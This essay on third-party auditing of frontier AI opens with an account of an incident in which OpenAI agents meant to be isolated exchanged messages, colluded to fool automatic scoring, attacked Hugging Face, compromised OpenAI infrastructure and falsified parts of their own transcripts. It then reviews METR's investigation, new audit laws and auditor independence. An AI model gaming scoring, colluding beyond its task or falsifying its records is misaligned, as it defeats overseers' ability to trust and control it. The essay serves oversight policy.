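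They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. The attack grew out of that effort, and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Some had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

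The researchers could also test whether OpenAI had left anything out, which is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to check. They had two sets of records, the agents' messages and the transcripts of what each agent had done. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. The test would have exposed a careless selection of transcripts, but not records forged to match, since OpenAI supplied both sets.

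The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' reasoning unedited. It is hard to imagine OpenAI publishing all this material. OpenAI let the researchers quote only thirty passages of that reasoning in public, while their private report contained more than a hundred. Because the researchers had confidential access, the public got a much better account of the attack than it would otherwise have had.

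But OpenAI decided what the account would cover. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company's own 37-page report, which came out on the same day and covered the wider story. The outside researchers had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore have independent findings about the attack itself but must rely on OpenAI for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues define an audit partly as verifying a company's claims, so this was not really an audit.

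The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They could not read all the text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but say they might have missed some.

### The rules now arriving

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). These frameworks are the developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must describe any failure to comply, but a company could comply fully with a weak plan. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the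 state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A serious audit could cost as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation, though $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

Other states have started by working out who may audit AI systems. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a group that campaigns for such laws, describes two California measures. One sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

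At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, contains a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, surveys the American proposals in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). CDT sees benefits in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest, but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build.

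The nearest deadline comes from the White House. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of each company's board by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary, with no date set for the auditors to finish. The dated commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see or publish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for a very shallow audit.

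### Auditors whom the company pays

Under both the Illinois law and the White House agreement, the company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and a company that expects an unfavorable audit can look for a less strict auditor.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, and the usual defence is that an accounting firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The example supports the critics at least as well. Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a great reputation to lose, and it was punished after investors had lost their money. It also earned more from other work for Enron than from the audit.

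Reputation may protect the public even less in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor with five clients who pay equally risks a fifth of its income by offending one, while a large accounting firm with thousands of clients can withstand the loss of one.

After Enron, the United States kept company audits confidential, rather than making companies publish all their books, and regulated auditors more strictly. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board, rather than its executives, responsible for hiring them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors, along with published financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people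 who move between auditors and developers. From their third level upwards, someone other than the company would have to fund the audits. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, which the overseer would use to pay the auditors it assigned.

These remedies answer most of the objection, but hardly any of them exist yet for AI. Until they do, a favorable report from an auditor the company chose and paid deserves less weight than an unfavorable one, because such an auditor has nothing to gain by inventing faults.

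### Access that the company can withdraw

OpenAI first gave the METR team two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly everything relevant. If it had refused, they would have had to generalise from a sample OpenAI had picked.

An auditor who knows this may hold back. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that METR needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. These concerns affected their judgment while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Not every organisation depends on these relationships as much. In the discussion below the LessWrong essay *Notes on axes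 of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

The obvious remedy is a legal right of access. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigation's LessWrong post, wanted OpenAI to grant the access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have, and wanted legislators to compel companies that refused. METR's proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

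Compulsory access has precedents in technology as well as aviation. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data. The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access, but its compliance audits are annual, and an incident like the one in July might need investigators within days.

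### Findings that the public cannot check

If an auditor reports that a company's controls are adequate and the evidence is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Investors accept this in financial audits, where they never see the auditor's working papers. But they see the accounts and know the accounting rules, and if a company runs out of money soon after a clean audit, they have reason to doubt the auditor. AI has no comparable set of settled rules, and a model may have a dangerous flaw for years before anything goes wrong.

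A second examiner can check the evidence without publishing it. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports at the third level and could inspect the audit itself. At the fourth level, several teams with no ties to each other would verify the same claims. Outsiders can also test some findings themselves if auditors state them precisely. For example, the city could check in an afternoon whether "the product gave the same score to the same claim in 998 of 1,000 repeated tests," but "the controls are adequate" is too vague to test.

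### A shortage of auditors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and many of them work for the developers. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. If former employees must wait two years before auditing their old company, their knowledge will be out of date by the time they can use it.

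The shortage of auditors looks manageable for the largest developers, because there are few of them, Illinois has given them until 2028, and governments can pay for training. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to increase the supply of assessors through grants and competitions, and to expand their own capacity to run evaluations. Legal protection would also help, since outside researchers risk claims of copyright or contract violation, according to NTIA. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

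The same remedies will not supply enough auditors for every welfare office, hospital and employer that buys an AI product. Most of these buyers will have to make do with simpler tests of outputs, which require thousands of realistic cases more than expertise in neural networks.

### Examiners who work inside the company

The deepest access usually requires working on the company's premises, as the METR team did, and the higher levels of assurance would require auditors to stay there for years. They would learn where to look and whom to ask, but they would also make friends, absorb the company's view of which risks are serious, and perhaps hope for a job there. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

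Financial auditing has the same problem, and American rules require the partner in charge of a public company's audit to hand over to someone else after five years. AI auditors could rotate too, though the new ones would lack some of what their predecessors had worked to learn. Embedded evaluators and outsiders with black-box access can also check each other. If the evaluators report that a model no longer gives a certain kind of dangerous answer, the outsiders can try to obtain one. They need no secrets to prove the evaluators wrong, and the evaluators will be more careful if they know that someone is trying. This works only for claims about outputs, so a second team would have to go inside to check for weaknesses in security or management.

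### What would still have to be public

Trust in an audited system is warranted only if the auditor's verdict would change when the system got worse, and the public would hear about it. Suppose an auditor has published forty favorable reports and no unfavorable ones. All forty companies may deserve them, or the auditor may pass everyone. Readers can tell which is true only if auditors publish failures as well as passes, and someone keeps a record of the verdicts to compare with later incidents. California's register of auditors would be a natural place for that record.

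Each report must also make its limits public. The METR report is a good example. It states who did the work, how long they had, who paid for what, which questions were off limits and what they could not verify. It opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see that the researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and will not mistake their silence for approval. Reports on systems that change often should also name the version examined and state what would make the findings out of date. In the city's case, that would be any new model from the provider.

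Some information is useful only to people outside the audit. A writer cannot learn from a confidential audit whether a developer used their essays. The council needs the fraud score's error rates for tenants and homeowners because it has to decide how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable, and no auditor has the authority to make that decision. Residents cannot object to the score unless they know it exists. The resident who scored 91 needs to hear about the missed appointments, since only that resident knows they were in hospital at the time.
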